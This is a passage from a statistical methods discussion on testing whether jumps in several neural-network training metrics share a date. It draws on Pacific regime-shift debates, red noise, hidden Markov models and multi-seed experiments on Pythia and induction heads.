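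The test starts from the assumption of a shared date, so with noisy metrics or few checkpoints it will seldom reject that assumption, even when the dates differ. An interval for the lag is more informative. Intervals of −50 to 120 steps and −2,000 to 2,500 steps both include zero, but only the first is good evidence that the jumps were close together.

### Regime shifts in the Pacific

Ecologists have debated whether simultaneous shifts in many series reveal a reorganization. In *Empirical evidence for North Pacific regime shifts in 1977 and 1989*, Hare and Mantua (2000) assembled 100 series from 1965 to 1997, 31 climatic and 69 biological. They reproduced known features of a shift in 1977 and identified another in 1989, which was clearer in the biological series than in the climatic ones.

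Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, tested a composite analysis that researchers had recently used to find regime shifts in climate records. They generated independent random series that fluctuated at the same frequencies as a well-known index of Pacific temperature. The analysis was likely to find regime shifts in these series, even though none contained one.

Red noise is random variation in which each value carries over part of the previous one:

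*x*(*t*) = φ × *x*(*t* − 1) + new noise

With φ at 0.9, the series can stay above or below its average for a long time, and these stretches are easy to mistake for regimes. An average over many values is also much less certain than it looks, because 19 of them carry about as much information about the average as one independent value.

Combining series does not necessarily remove the problem. Suppose a researcher picks a date, takes 100 independent series, flips the sign of those that are lower after the date than before, and averages all 100. This can seem harmless when the direction of an index is arbitrary. If the before-and-after differences are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *s*, their average after flipping is about 0.8*s*, with a standard error of 0.06*s*. Noise alone would give the composite a shift 13 standard errors from zero. The same could happen with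 training curves, since the components in trajectory PCA have arbitrary signs and researchers tend to select metrics because they changed.

In their *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006), Rudnick and Davis said that they had not concluded whether true regimes exist. They had shown only that the method found shifts too easily. *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific* (Overland, Percival and Mofjeld, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "regime". A regime can be one of several stable states with rapid transitions between them, or just a period of years with a different average. A purely random process can produce regimes in the second sense. The term "phase" can be ambiguous in the same way in research on training.

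### Simulating runs without a shared event

For training curves, a researcher can run a similar check by simulating metrics that have no common event:

1. Fit a smooth trend to each metric, leaving out the suspected jumps, and treat the remaining variation as noise.
2. Estimate how strongly the noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, and how strongly it is correlated between metrics.
3. Generate several thousand artificial runs with the same trends and new noise of the same kind.
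4. Keep only the steps at which the real run had checkpoints, and repeat the whole analysis, including any smoothing and the choice of window.
5. Count how many artificial runs agree at least as closely as the real one.

To test whether the jumps are real, the researcher generates artificial runs without jumps, as Rudnick and Davis did. To test whether real jumps coincide by chance, the researcher gives each metric in the artificial runs a jump of the observed size at an independently chosen date. If jumps in other runs cluster early in training, these dates should too, because drawing them evenly from the whole run would make chance agreement look too rare.

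If the jump dates agree as closely in 40 of 1,000 artificial runs as in the real one, coincidence would produce agreement that close about 4% of the time. The simulation leaves out scheduled changes and other shared causes unless the researcher includes them.

Researchers can instead remove the red noise before looking for shifts, which is called prewhitening. They subtract φ times the previous value from each value. However, a real jump makes neighbouring values more alike, which raises the estimate of φ, and subtracting too much can then erase the jump. *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection* (Rodionov, 2006) estimates φ from subsamples of the series and corrects the estimate for bias. Prewhitening weakens real shifts even when φ is right. If φ is 0.9, a shift keeps its full size only in the first value after it and shrinks to a tenth of that size in later values.

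### Hidden states

Instead of dating the jump in each metric separately, a researcher can use a statistical model to divide the run into stages. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. The model treats each checkpoint as belonging to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for the 14 statistics and its own probabilities of leading to the other states. The date of a jump is the checkpoint where the most likely state changes.

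To choose the number of states, Hu and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of their runs and scored it on the rest by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × log-likelihood

An extra state lowers the score, which is better, only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for the added parameters. This guards against a needlessly complicated model, but it does not test whether training has distinct stages. A metric that drifts steadily from 0 to 1 has no stages, yet five states with different averages will fit it much better than one.

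The five states that van der Wal and colleagues identified in the Pythia runs came from the same method. The stable runs changed state at these steps, given here with the spread over seeds:

| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
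| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the smallest of these models, the later changes divide the rest of the 143,000 steps into nearly equal stretches of 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000. Dividing a steady drift into states would give nearly the same dates, so these changes are weak evidence of separate events, even though they recur across seeds.

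A hidden-state model fitted to all the metrics together also can't test for a shared date, because it gives each change of state a single date for all of them. Fitting separate models to the weights, the attention statistics and the losses, then comparing when each one changes state, would be a fairer test. Hidden states are more useful for comparing runs, since they can show that one run went through a different sequence of states from the others.

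### One schedule, many seeds

The most informative design is to train many copies of a network on the same schedule with different random seeds, and to date the jump in each metric separately in every copy. A single run gives only one lag between any two metrics' jumps, so repeated runs are needed to show whether, in copies where one metric jumps early, the others do too.

The dates in this table are invented. Each cell gives the step at which prefix matching jumps, followed by the step at which in-context learning jumps:

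| Seed | Dates move together | Dates vary separately | Dates stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 / 2,200 | 2,100 / 2,900 | 2,400 / 2,500 |
| 2 | 2,600 / 2,700 | 2,600 / 2,200 | 2,400 / 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,900 / 2,000 | 1,900 / 2,500 | 2,400 / 2,500 |
| 4 | 3,000 / 3,050 | 3,000 / 2,800 | 2,400 / 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,400 / 2,550 | 2,400 / 2,100 | 2,400 / 2,500 |
| Average | 2,400 / 2,500 | 2,400 / 2,500 | 2,400 / 2,500 |

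The averages are the same in all three columns, so a plot of average dates could not tell the cases apart.

When the dates move together across runs, prefix matching jumps anywhere from step 1,900 to step 3,000, but in-context learning always jumps 50 to 150 steps later. Every run used the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't have set the dates. Something that differed between runs shifted both dates.

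When the dates of the two jumps vary separately, the lag ranges from −400 to 800 steps, and an early jump in one metric doesn't help predict when the other will jump. The average lag is small only because positive and negative lags partly cancel.

When the timing of the jumps does not vary across seeds, either the training schedule or an internal process that takes about the same number of steps with any seed may have caused both jumps. Running more seeds would not help distinguish these explanations, so the next experiment should change the schedule, for example by lengthening warmup.

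### What repeated runs have found

Grokking is the clearest example of a jump whose date varies between runs. Hu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with 40 seeds and dated convergence at the first checkpoint where accuracy on unseen examples passed a threshold slightly below its maximum. Some runs converged thousands of epochs before others, so the schedule alone can't have determined the date. When the runs that generalized fastest left the first hidden state, the size of their weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. In slower runs it fell by either 0.59 or 2.08. The change in the weights was therefore related to how quickly a run generalized, but this result doesn't compare two separately dated jumps.

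In an image-recognition network, by contrast, all 40 runs passed through the same hidden states in the same order. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and residual connections, two components that stabilize training, the runs became more variable. Changes that stabilized the grokking networks made their runs less variable. How much the dates vary therefore depends partly on the architecture, and jumps that keep the same date across seeds may only mean that training is stable.

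The Pythia runs mostly resemble the column of fixed dates. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first change of hidden state came at step 2,000 for every seed, at about the end of warmup. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so smaller differences between seeds could have gone undetected. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal any connection with circuit formation, and that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

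Their model with 410 million parameters is more promising. Even among its eight stable runs, the timing of the first change of state varied by more than 20,000 steps. A researcher could date the formation of induction heads and the jumps in probe scores and benchmark accuracy in each of these runs, then check whether the runs that changed state late also jumped late on these metrics.

Van der Wal and colleagues did not date the emergence of induction heads in each run, but they noted that the changes near step 1,000 agree with the 2.5 billion tokens reported by Olsson and colleagues. A formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted partly to Pythia models puts emergence earlier, at about step 400, between the saved checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Part of the difference may come from dating the start of the rise, but a date taken from other models can't show whether it does.

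Converted from updates to tokens, the emergence points in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds are:

| Batch size × context length | Average date (millions of tokens) | Standard deviation over seeds | Gap between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 21 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 16 × 256 | 28 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 53 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 94 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 127 | 6.7 | 100 |
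| 512 × 1,024 | 426 | 33 | 100 |

In every setting, the spread in dates across seeds is smaller than the gap between checkpoints. A fitted joint can fall between two checkpoints, so the dates may be more precise than the gaps suggest, but only if the score really rises in a straight line. These runs are good evidence that the seed matters much less than the batch size and context length, but they can't show whether the smaller differences between seeds were real.

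In every setting, the learning rate warmed up over the first 10 million tokens and then declined over the rest of a billion-token run. The point of emergence still ranged from 21 million to 426 million tokens across settings, and the number of updates before it ranged from about 20,000 down to about 800. No fixed point in the schedule, counted in tokens or in updates, can explain these dates.

Changing the settings can also test whether metrics move together. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the date of each of their four metrics. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the unrounded formulas give these dates in updates:

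| Metric | Batch of 16 | Batch of 512 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 2,900 | 810 | 3.6 |
| Head's direct effect on the correct token | 3,170 | 860 | 3.7 |
| Average rank of the correct token | 3,410 | 630 | 5.4 |
| Share of correct tokens ranked first | 9,200 | 1,180 | 7.8 |

When the batch size changes, the jumps in the two metrics of individual heads shift by almost the same amount. The jump in accuracy shifts in the same direction but much further. It comes about three times as late as the jump in prefix matching with the small batch, and about one and a half times as late with the large one. The threshold used for accuracy probably explains some of this, but a fixed delay between the heads and the behaviour would not. For the average rank, the difference from prefix matching is within the uncertainty of the fits.

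### What shared variation leaves open

Dates can move together across seeds even when the metrics respond to separate events, because some runs may learn everything more slowly. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms form at steps 2,000 and 3,000 in one run. In a run that takes 20% more steps to learn everything, they would form at steps 2,400 and 3,600. Across many runs that differ only in overall speed, the two dates would be perfectly correlated.

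A control metric helps to detect this. The researcher could date an event that should be unrelated to the suspected mechanism, such as the model mastering common word pairs, and check whether the jump dates still vary together among runs with similar control dates. In the example, the lag between jumps grows from 1,000 to 1,200 steps, in proportion to the dates themselves, which general speed could explain. A lag that stayed short in both fast and slow runs would be harder to explain that way.

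Changing the seed may also change both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, as it did in van der Wal and colleagues' runs. A stretch of unusual text could then appear at a different step in each run and make every metric jump at that step. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the order of the data fixed while changing the initial weights, then do the reverse. If the dates of the jumps move together only when the data order changes, the text is the most likely cause.

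Shared variation also can't separate a single mechanism from an earlier change that enabled several, since either would move all the dates together.

A correlation is also weaker evidence when there are few runs. If the jump dates of two metrics are unrelated and normally distributed, three seeds will give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. With ten seeds, the number van der Wal and colleagues used for each model size, this would happen about one time in 5,000.
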